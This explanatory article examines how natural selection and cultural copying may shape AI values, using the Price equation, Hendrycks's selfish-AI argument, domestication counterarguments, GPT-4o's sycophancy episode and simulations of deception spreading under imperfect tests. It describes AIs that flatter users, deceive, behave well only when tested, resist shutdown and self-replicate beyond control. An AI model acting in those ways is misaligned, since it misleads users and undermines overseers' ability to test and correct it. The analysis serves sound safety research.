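# Natural selection and cultural copying as influences on AI values and behaviour

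## How can natural selection act on AI systems?

Natural selection is the process by which some variants in a population become more common because they leave more copies or descendants than others. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals in 1859. Some researchers now argue that it also acts on artificial intelligence, or soon will. On this view, the values and dispositions that persist among AI systems will depend less on what designers intend than on which systems people copy, use and build upon. Similar speculation dates back to 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants" (quoted in Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine*). Current interest in the question is largely due to Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

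### Three conditions, none of them about genes

The usual test for whether natural selection applies comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970). A population will evolve as long as its members differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect success (inheritance), and different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.

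Natural selection doesn't require genes, or even life. Lewontin pointed out that offspring could resemble their parents because of culture just as well as chromosomes. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes a larger part of the mixture. Selection can even act on loose molecules. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let strands of RNA multiply with the help of an enzyme. One mutant strand resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strand every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

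Fitness here means how much a variant propagates in a given environment, not how good it is. For an AI system, it could mean the number of running copies, the amount of use, the number of later models that developers derive from it, or how often other developers imitate it. Hendrycks uses the term for propagation in general, while Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses it for the computing resources that people allot to a program's descendants. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a claim that a trait "raises fitness" is incomplete unless its author specifies the measure.

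Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme", by analogy with "gene", for a unit of culture that spreads by copying, such as an idea or a style of speech. Hendrycks gives the example of alchemy. People taught one another the ideas that seemed to explain how materials behave, let others die out, and over centuries arrived at chemistry. Such copying is inexact, but inheritance requires only some similarity between one version and the next.

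These conditions are easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich stress that a process can meet them to a greater or lesser degree, and they list marginal cases such as most computer viruses, which reproduce at different rates but have no source of new variation.

### What AI systems pass on

A similar difficulty arises with the most obvious thing to copy in an AI system, its weights. The large language models behind today's chatbots consist mainly of these numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the file of weights can copy it exactly, so each copy inherits everything from the original. But Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that a model that reproduces only by copying its file cannot evolve, because no new variants ever appear. Selection could still favour some existing files over others, but only until one was left.

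Fine-tunes supply the missing variation. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further on new data, so it starts from its parent's weights and departs from them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, and found that models from the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do. The study measured resemblance in descriptive labels and documentation, such as licence and language, so it is evidence that some traits pass down these lineages, but not yet that values do.

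Designs and training data can pass from one model to the next even when no weights do. Developers who train a new model from scratch usually reuse an architecture and datasets that worked before. In an extreme case that Hintze built in the laboratory, a small language model with about 1.2 million weights learned to emit a 1,791-byte program that, when run, trained a new model to emit the same program. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. Hintze then added a block of comments, text that the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one surviving offspring, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs." All 20 of its offspring carried the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them. The variation was therefore inherited entirely through training data.

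Prompts and personas are even easier to copy. A prompt is text that a user or firm gives a model to steer it. A persona is a recognisable character that the model adopts, and a prompt or saved transcript can recreate it elsewhere, sometimes on another company's model. Copying either takes seconds and doesn't change the model's weights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a distinction from the philosophy of biology that is useful when so many things can be copied. Replicators produce copies of themselves, while interactors interact as wholes with their environment and do well or badly there. Users respond to a chatbot's behaviour without seeing its weights, and some file or text behind that behaviour then spreads. If people come to prefer a cheerful assistant, the cheerfulness may come from the weights or the prompt, and it will persist only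 if somebody copies the part that produces it.

### Four places where selection occurs

Of the four, training is the most doubtful as a case of natural selection. In ordinary training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights of a single model to reduce its errors. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these adjustments as part of a model's development, comparable to the growth of an organism, because the entities that reproduce are whole trained models. Selection in the strict sense begins when a training process makes several variants and discards some. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, which Lo and Zhao (2026) discuss in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, AI agents modify their own code, evaluate the results, and keep the successful changes for later rounds. Each round is a generation. More loosely, one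 can treat the behaviours within a single model as the population, since training by reward makes the rewarded behaviours more frequent. Each update of the weights is then a generation.

Developers select when they decide which models to release and which to build on. Here a generation is the step from a parent model to a model derived from it, and a model's fitness is its number of descendants. Laufer and colleagues trace one family from IBM's granite-3.1 model. It had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest compressed versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, and one left far more than the other. The family came to 147 models over five generations.

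Choices at this level can change the training data. *Task Ecologies* reports an experiment on populations of very small language models, each with a heritable "recipe", the fraction of its training code that still contained brackets. Models that were better at telling correctly bracketed code from scrambled code were more likely to become parents. Over 25 generations the average fraction rose from 0.47 to 0.89, although the experiment did not select on the recipe directly. According to the paper, its assumptions are more plausible in populations like these than in the commercial market.

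In that market, users and firms pick from what developers offer. More use of a model means more machines running its weights, so its fitness is its share of use. A generation is the time between one choice and the next, which is a conversation or a month's subscription for a person and the length of a contract for a firm. These choices change which existing variants are common but create no new ones, and they influence later models only through developers who notice what succeeds. Hendrycks's example of web browsers shows both steps. People abandoned Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with many sites, and Microsoft then moved to a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

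Natural selection can act on memes as people copy text, independently of developers' decisions about releases. People post prompts, transcripts and model outputs, other people copy the ones they like, and some of this text ends up in the training data of later models. A generation may be as short as one copy and paste, or as long as the time between a text's publication and the training of a model on it. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) uses the longer generation, in which a parent model produces samples and a child model learns from them, sometimes with verified real data mixed in.

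A trait may do better in some of the four places than in others. Lewontin discusses a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle outbreeds the normal one inside the cell, but a fungus with only the abnormal kind dies. Similarly, a chatbot that flatters people might gain users but fail its developer's tests.

### The Price equation

To find out what happens to flattery overall, one has to add the effect of selection to the effect of whatever changes during copying. The theorist George Price published an equation that does this in the early 1970s. In the form that Frank (2012) gives in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, it reads:

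mean(w) × Δmean(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, which is 1 or 0 if the trait is simply present or absent. Fitness, w, is the number of successors a parent leaves, and mean(w) is its average. Δmean(z) is the change in the average trait value from the parents to their successors. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more successors. It equals the average of w × z over all parents, minus mean(w) × mean(z). Δz is the average trait value of a parent's successors minus the parent's own value. E(w × Δz) is the average of w × Δz over all parents, so it gives more weight to changes in lineages that leave many successors.

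The derivation takes only simple algebra. A parent with trait z leaves w successors, whose average trait is z + Δz. The average over all successors is therefore E(w × z) + E(w × Δz), divided by mean(w). Multiplying both sides by mean(w) and subtracting mean(w) × mean(z) gives the equation. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance the selection term and the remainder the transmission term.

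In an invented example, 50 of 100 deployed copies of a chatbot flatter their users. Each flatterer leaves 1.2 successors on average and each of the others leaves 0.8, so mean(w) is 1 and the next generation also has 100 copies. The average of w × z is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and subtracting mean(w) × mean(z), which is 1 × 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.1. If every successor is just like its parent, the transmission term is zero and flattery rises from 50% to 60%.

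Now suppose the developer retrains the successors, and this removes the trait from ten of the flatterers' 60 successors, returning the share to 50%. In the equation, Δz is −1/6 for each flattering parent and zero for the rest, so the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−1/6) = −0.1, which cancels the covariance. Selection for flattery is as strong as before, but someone who looked only at the shares would see no change and might conclude that there was no selection.

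If the same rates continue, the share of flatterers settles at 50% from almost any starting point, rising if it starts lower and falling if it starts higher. Retraining at this rate limits flattery but doesn't eliminate it. To eliminate it, retraining would have to remove the trait from at least one in three of the flatterers' successors in every generation. If the developer stopped retraining when the share was 50%, the share would rise to 60% in one generation and about 69% in the next.

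A trait can also spread without selection. If a developer trained flattery into every model, flattery would spread even if all models left equally many successors. This matters more for AI than for most organisms. Harris contrasts genetic mutations, which are small and random, with the large, directed changes possible when AI systems design their descendants. Retraining by people is also directed. Lo and Zhao also model what they call Lamarckian evolution, in which individuals pass on improvements they acquired by learning, as a fine-tuned model does. For AI, the transmission term may therefore often be larger than the selection term.

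Some critics find the Price equation empty because it holds whatever happens. Gardner accepts that it is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but defends it as a general definition of selection. The equation is also hard to apply without good records. Frank notes that one can infer the fitness of each type from two populations and a list of who descends from whom. Even with that list, chance alone (what biologists call random drift) could produce a covariance between a trait and fitness among only 100 copies. Outsiders have no such list for many AI systems because, as Laufer and colleagues point out, the weights, code and training data of fully closed models stay hidden.

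## Does competition favour selfish AIs?

Hendrycks argues that competition does favour selfish AIs. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armed forces in a race will drop safety measures that slow them down. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will probably be selfish, which Hendrycks takes to mean that they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. A few careful developers could not prevent this, because others would still build less altruistic AIs, and those would win the competition.

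### "Don't get caught"

Hendrycks tells a story about side-constraints, the limits that a company places on how an agent may pursue its goal. Most companies tell their agents "don't break the law," but a less responsible one tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law." That agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it has more options than its rivals, and occasionally one of those extra options makes money. Other companies copy the more capable design, though nobody in the story sets out to build a deceitful AI. Meanwhile, managers who have seen no errors for months stop checking their agents' work to save money, and give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

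Extra options are an advantage only if using them is profitable. Suppose an agent can gain $10,000 by breaking a law, and its company loses $300,000 if it is caught (the figures are invented). If the authorities catch one offence in fifty, the expected cost is $6,000, and the company gains $4,000 per offence on average. If they catch one in twenty, the expected cost is $15,000, and the company loses $5,000 on average. A shrewd agent would then obey the law, and would do no better than an agent that always obeys it. A design's fitness here is the number of companies that adopt it, so strict enforcement could remove most of the advantage of a weak constraint, or even reverse it if customers prefer an agent that they know won't cheat.

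Hendrycks also supports the first premise with a historical example. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and performed better, but even their makers could not fully explain what the systems did. Developers accepted this loss because they were competing on performance. This is fair evidence that competition can weaken a safety property, but it is not evidence of selfishness, since a system that nobody understands may still do what people ask.

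### Why humans might be left out

Natural selection doesn't always produce selfishness. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and worker ants spend their lives serving a queen. Biologists have proposed several mechanisms to explain such behaviour, but Hendrycks doubts that any of them would protect people from advanced AIs.

Reciprocity is the simplest way for cooperation to evolve. An animal helps another that will return the favour, or helps in public and gains a reputation that brings help from others. This works only between parties that have something to offer each other. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, and Hendrycks expects far more capable AIs to have as little reason to cooperate with humans, though they might well trade favours among themselves.

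Kin selection explains help between relatives, which tend to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when a gene for helping will spread:

r × b > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the relative, both in offspring, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a sibling can raise three more meets the condition, because 1/2 × 3 is greater than 1. Hendrycks reverses the rule, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must exceed relatedness when it must be smaller, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. Between a person and an AI, r is about zero, so no benefit is large enough. Between two copies of the same model, r is close to 1, so the rule favours almost any help whose benefit exceeds its cost. If kin selection acts on AIs at all, it should make them favour one another.

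Group selection is the idea that groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. Hendrycks argues that it would favour AIs that cooperate with humans only if groups of AIs and humans outperformed groups of AIs alone, which is unlikely once humans contribute nothing. Groups whose members cooperate with each other can also be cruel to other groups, as chimpanzees are.

These mechanisms all explain how helping can evolve when it leaves the helper worse off. At present, an AI loses nothing by helping people, because people decide which AIs to copy, and usefulness is one reason they copy them. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity makes sense for as long as humans can benefit AIs. The prediction is therefore about a later period, when AIs no longer depend on people for computers, money or permission, and it holds only if competition leads to that period.

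Hendrycks proposes three kinds of remedy to substitute for the missing mechanisms. The first is better training objectives, which might draw on a simulated "moral parliament" of rival ethical theories. The second is internal safety, which includes an artificial conscience that blocks immoral actions and tools for inspecting a model's internals. The third is institutions, which include government regulation and a "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and humans that would restrain any AI that tried to seize power. Hendrycks expects selection to work against each of these and recommends using them together.

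### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it tends to increase the spread of its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. In the appendix, this covers an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it doesn't know what a human is, and a charming AI that people would hate to lose. A worker bee that dies defending its hive is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because the relatives it protects carry the same genes.

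Boudry and Friederich point out that the same reasoning would make cocker spaniels selfish. One could say that the spaniels' genes produce floppy ears to manipulate breeders into copying them. Boudry and Friederich call this description "not strictly wrong" but misleading, because the breeders' taste already explains the ears. In the ordinary sense, a selfish agent puts its own interests first. They would call an AI selfish in this sense if its continued existence were one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted.

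Whether "spreads well" implies "disregards humans" depends on which meaning of "selfish" one uses. In the broad sense, the second premise is close to true by definition, since whatever spreads must have traits that help it spread. But the conclusion, that AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, requires something like the ordinary sense. A translation program that puts translators out of work has spread at their expense, but it has also done exactly what its buyers wanted, and it would stop if they switched it off. The harm to the translators is real, but it isn't evidence of how the program would respond to an instruction it had some reason to resist.

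Hendrycks has better examples. Besides the agent that avoids getting caught, he imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so involved in a company's daily work that shutting it down would be painful. The second is more likely to survive, even if nobody intends it. This specific claim about how a trait affects fitness could be right. Whether selection favours such traits in general depends on who selects the AIs and what they reward.

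### Breeding and domestication

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but think we can infer little from this about which traits will spread. They use a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith to judge how Darwinian a process is. AI development differs from the standard biological cases in that engineers make large, directed changes and copy freely from competitors. Organisms in those cases inherit only from their parents, whereas an improvement in one AI lineage may soon turn up in others.

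Neither difference is very reassuring by itself. Bacteria borrow genes too, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that this lets them acquire antibiotic resistance without waiting for the right mutation. A profitable way of evading regulators could pass between AI companies just as easily. Directed changes can also speed up evolution towards whatever selection favours. Boudry and Friederich put more weight on who guides the selection than on either difference.

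Boudry and Friederich compare today's AIs to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control to get the traits they want. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding. The dogs were still competing, but those least inclined to dominate people won. Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AIs are domesticated too, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5 did not arise from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. They add that domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AIs to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to fight.

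Domestication has no sharp boundary. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard their domestication as incomplete. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others, and that domestic species arose through other kinds of interaction besides human control. There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether AIs are domesticated, but we can still ask who decides which versions of a particular system to copy.

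A harder objection is that the breeders also compete. Even if people make every decision, a market might push them towards AIs that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich answer with the examples of aviation and nuclear power. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers care about crashes and a bad record can ruin a company. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, although some critics expected it to grow more dangerous as companies cut costs.

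Both industries had strict regulators, and Hendrycks also cites aviation as a model for regulating AI. The comparison therefore suggests that competition can improve safety where buyers notice failures and where regulators and courts penalise companies for them. A plane crash harms the airline's own customers, but a company may never learn that its AI agent has deceived somebody else's. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI also has many more uses than a reactor, so it can fail in many more ways, and that engineers understand much less of how it works. They reply that breeders' selection wasn't blind, even though breeders worked for centuries without understanding heredity and some of their potatoes turned out poisonous.

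Hendrycks anticipates much of this in the appendix. He argues that people nominally in control mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may differ from what they would ideally choose. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, and calling it artificial makes little difference. A developer who breeds selfishness out of an AI may only make it less fit than a rival's. Once people depend on a system, it may be too late to select against it.

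This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that breeders are free to choose, but it doesn't show which way competition pushes them. If customers pay for obedience, competition will force developers to supply it, even those who would rather not. Hendrycks's argument also requires that deceptive or power-seeking agents earn more for the people who deploy them, which will be true in only some markets.

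### The submissive AI

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes the opposite prediction. Living things must keep themselves alive, and selection has given them drives to do so. AI systems produce answers for users, while data-centre staff keep the machines running, so nothing has selected AI systems for looking after themselves. Users keep the systems that please them, so Heylighen concludes that selection makes AIs submissive and sycophantic, which means they flatter and agree with their users. This is also dangerous, because a chatbot that agrees with everything can confirm a disturbed person's delusions.

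Heylighen argues for the prediction but doesn't test it, and cites Boudry and Friederich for part of the argument, so the two papers don't independently support each other. The prediction also only partly separates the two sides. Hendrycks lists "yes-man" behaviour among the traits that could spread, because people reward an AI for saying what they already believe. A flattering chatbot is selfish in his broad sense and submissive in Heylighen's. Telling the theories apart would require a case in which an AI can't both please its user and spread further, such as when the user wants to switch it off.

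### Breeders and ecosystems

Heylighen assumes that users do the selecting. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less sure that this will last. In a 2026 article in *PNAS*, they warn of "evolvable AI", whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

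In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the distinction and equates it with his own between domesticated and feral AIs. One of the trio's examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of the parasites. Boudry and the trio disagree about how close real AI development is to this kind of ecosystem. The trio think that the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, is "edging closer". Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that decide which of its agents have offspring.

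The trio also think that the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether they can control a cow. Developers select AIs for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because they have more of it. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves. The example shows that ability in one narrow task doesn't bring a desire for power, but leaves open what happens when people select for planning or persuasion.

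Another objection is that AIs can have many breeders. When a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, companies and criminals can all modify and copy it. Even if the original developer selected for docility, a platform may select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters, and an attacker for offensive capability. Boudry replies that crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, which makes it less likely that every lineage will end up with the same character. He adds that people want the harmful traits and select for them, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. This is a fair point about who is to blame, but in making it he concedes that harmful traits can spread while people are in full control, which is a large part of what worries Hendrycks.

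Boudry condensed these arguments into a letter to *PNAS*, "Domesticated, not feral". It appeared in July 2026 with *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control. Breeders can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that an AI able to deceive people could gain influence over them, and with it the means to reproduce.

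Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years. He denies that language models deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether its deception succeeds. This seems too strong, because developers decide which models to release partly by testing them. A model that behaves well only in tests could therefore have more descendants than one that shows its faults. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that cut their emissions during official tests. Selection could favour similar behaviour in AIs without any AI having a goal of its own.

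Boudry and Friederich have a stronger objection to the Darwinian version of this. Deception would have to build up over many generations, each a little more selfish than the last, without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry says that in practice, companies retrain a model when they find it behaving deceptively. How well this works depends on how much of the deception they find.

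### If people lose control of reproduction

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's argument as it would apply to AIs that reproduced without human supervision. If such AIs varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection would favour those best at surviving, and these could resist attempts to shut them down. Boudry also accepts the trio's warning that imperfect attempts to eradicate these AIs would make things worse by sparing those best at evasion, as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria. He supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

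They disagree about how near this is and how badly it would end. AI systems can already copy themselves without authorisation, according to Müller and colleagues, although this ability did not come from evolution. Boudry thinks that some AIs will probably escape at some point, by accident or because somebody releases them, but he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that well-behaved AIs could help to hunt down the feral ones. Szathmáry is much more pessimistic, and warns in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that evolvable AI could replace humans or at least dominate them. Parasites and computer viruses support Boudry's view only up to a point, because they can't reason about the people trying to stop them.

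Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell whether a breeder scenario is turning into an ecosystem. They would check whether a system can create new instances of itself; whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one version to the next; whether it can vary them; whether something, such as a benchmark or the market, rewards some variants over others; and whether the system can act on the outside world, for instance by using cloud computers. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent and to prevent the agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

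## What is being selected among today's models, and can it be measured?

Hendrycks's paper contains no formal model of selection, which the economist Tyler Cowen criticised in April 2023 in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He pointed out that biology and economics have many such models, and asked why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions without one. Cowen wanted a model to account for people reproducing and recommending the AIs that please them. He doubted that this would favour ruthless AIs, since few employers look for ruthless staff. He also wanted it to include contracts between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Economists have long studied how such contracts get good work from people whose interests differ from their employer's. Cowen added that if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them,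 which would itself be a form of selection.

Without a model, the theory can also become circular. If "fit" just means "whatever persists", the fittest AIs will persist no matter what happens. Flattering chatbots would count as fit if they spread, but so would blunt ones. To avoid this, a researcher has to choose a measure of fitness in advance, measure the trait independently, and forecast the trait's share in the next generation. For example, users' approval couldn't be the measure of both fitness and flattery, because the two would then always agree.

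In the earlier example of 100 chatbots, we would forecast that the share of flatterers rises from 50% to 60%. We must also allow for chance and for retraining, which could cancel the rise. If each of the 100 successors has a 60% chance of being a flatterer, the standard deviation of their share is about five percentage points, so a result of 52% would hardly count against the forecast. With 10,000 successors, the standard deviation is half a point, and a result of 52% would refute the forecast.

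### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

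Users' approval counted again when OpenAI decided whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the next day the company began to restore the earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

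Selection favoured flattery while approval decided what OpenAI trained and released, then turned against it once the company saw the results. Cowen was right that people reproduce the AIs that please them, but in this case they were pleased by a fault. The episode also fits the domestication picture, since OpenAI, acting as the breeder, noticed the fault and removed it within days. It is weaker as a test of the theory, because Hendrycks had listed "yes-man" behaviour among the traits that could spread without forecasting how far or how fast, and OpenAI had measured approval but not flattery.

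GPT-4o came under selection again that August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would watch how many people used GPT-4o when deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

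In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez puts this at about 100,000 people. These users also protested, but this time OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still access the model through the company's programming interface, which some users were already using to build their own versions.

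The figure of 0.1% is a poor measure of what people wanted, since users on the free plan couldn't choose GPT-4o. It also doesn't measure whether developers copied the model's traits. OpenAI says that users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Measured by use, GPT-4o's fitness in ChatGPT fell to zero, but one of its traits may have passed to its successors. Warmth and flattery are different traits, so researchers would have to measure each separately to find out which of them the later models inherited.

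### Family trees on Hugging Face

Open models leave better records of descent, because developers who publish a model on Hugging Face can state which model they started from. Even so, which model is fittest depends on how fitness is measured. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, but the one with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tunes received 21% of downloads and compressed versions only 4%, although compressed versions made up thirteen of the eighteen children in the IBM family described earlier.

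Laufer and colleagues tracked each model's licence, languages and task, and the length and wording of its model card (the document that describes it), but not its values. The traits they tracked changed quickly. The licence differed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, and the task in 23%. Most changes also went in a consistent direction. Restrictive commercial licences changed to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Models that supported many languages had children that listed only English, and the average child's model card was half as long as its parent's. Two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would make them resemble each other less, since each child would differ from the parent in its own way.

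Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect market pressure or developers' habits. Whatever their cause, changes between parent and child belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection for permissive licences would mean that models with such licences had more children than others, which has to be measured separately. Some of the changes probably come from software tools, since about 30% of derived models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

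Developers also don't always log a model's parent, and changes to the website affect what they report. But the weights are public, so a researcher could give parents and children the same test of a trait, such as flattery or honesty, and then measure each parent's fitness by counting the fine-tunes it acquires over the following year.

### Selection by test score

Simulations avoid the problem of missing records because the researcher decides what every model contains. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) gives each model a fixed number of "beliefs". Every belief has a true value, which is positive if it does good in the world, and an alignment signal, which is what a test measures. A belief is deceptive if it does harm but scores well, whether or not anything intends to deceive. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be parents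 of the next generation.

Two parameters control the process. The correlation between signal and value, ρ, measures how good the test is. At ρ = 1 the test identifies harmful beliefs perfectly, and at ρ = 0 it gives no information about them. The strength of selection, β, determines how much a higher score increases a model's chance of reproducing, which is proportional to e^(β × score). A model that scores 0.1 higher than another is 1.1 times as likely to reproduce when β is 1, and 4.5 times as likely when β is 15.

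In the simplest version, without mutation, ρ mattered far more than β. Raising β mainly made the population settle sooner. The starting share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which gives 25% at ρ = 0. The final share at ρ = 0 averaged 34.7%, so selection by a useless test increased deception. At ρ = 1, no deceptive beliefs remained. But the models didn't become more harmful overall, because harmful beliefs that passed the test had replaced harmful beliefs that failed it. Half of all beliefs were harmful at the start, and the average true value was still close to zero at the end.

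In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. With only 10% of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 31.8%, which Eicher calls "a troubling result". But the two figures aren't comparable, because the 31.8% includes every harmful belief that scores well, and many of these come from the neutral cluster, whose average value is barely above zero. If the other two clusters share the remaining beliefs equally, and value and signal vary independently within each cluster with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1, then 23% to 26% of beliefs were already deceptive at the start. On those assumptions, the share rose by six to nine percentage points rather than tripling.

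Mutation, which replaces some of a child's beliefs with random ones, gave selection more variation to act on. With β at 15, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. The average true value stayed slightly below zero and was a little lower under strong selection than under weak. Higher scores therefore brought no benefit to the world, which is the danger of selecting on an imperfect test.

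Eicher also tried tests that became better at detecting harm over time, which reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Replacing old questions with ones aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the true value. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raising the true value without a detectable change in scores.

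This is the kind of model Cowen asked for, although selection is by a test rather than by customer satisfaction. Eicher acknowledges that real beliefs aren't separate units with fixed values, that evaluators differ, and that the starting mixture may not resemble any real one. The simulation also doesn't estimate ρ for any real alignment test, so for now it can show how a bad test might spread deception but can't forecast how much to expect.

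### When all copies share the same luck

In Eicher's simulation, a model's chance of reproducing depends on its own score. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, examine what happens when reproduction depends on one event that affects every copy at once. They imagine a lineage in which, each generation, all copies face the same choice between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. Copies that made the rewarded choice leave m successors each, the rest leave none, and fitness is the number of copies.

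For a single copy, it is best to do the task every time, which succeeds 80% of the time. For the lineage this is fatal, because the first generation that rewards conduct leaves no survivors. If a share f of the copies does the task, the lineage grows by a factor of m × f in a task generation and m × (1 − f) in a conduct generation. Its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

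log(m) + 0.8 × log(f) + 0.2 × log(1 − f)

This is highest when 0.8/f equals 0.2/(1 − f), so f is 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage therefore matches the odds. The table shows the results over ten generations when m is 2, where eight generations reward the task and two reward conduct.

| Share of copies doing the task | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Size of lineage after ten generations (start = 1) |
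|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

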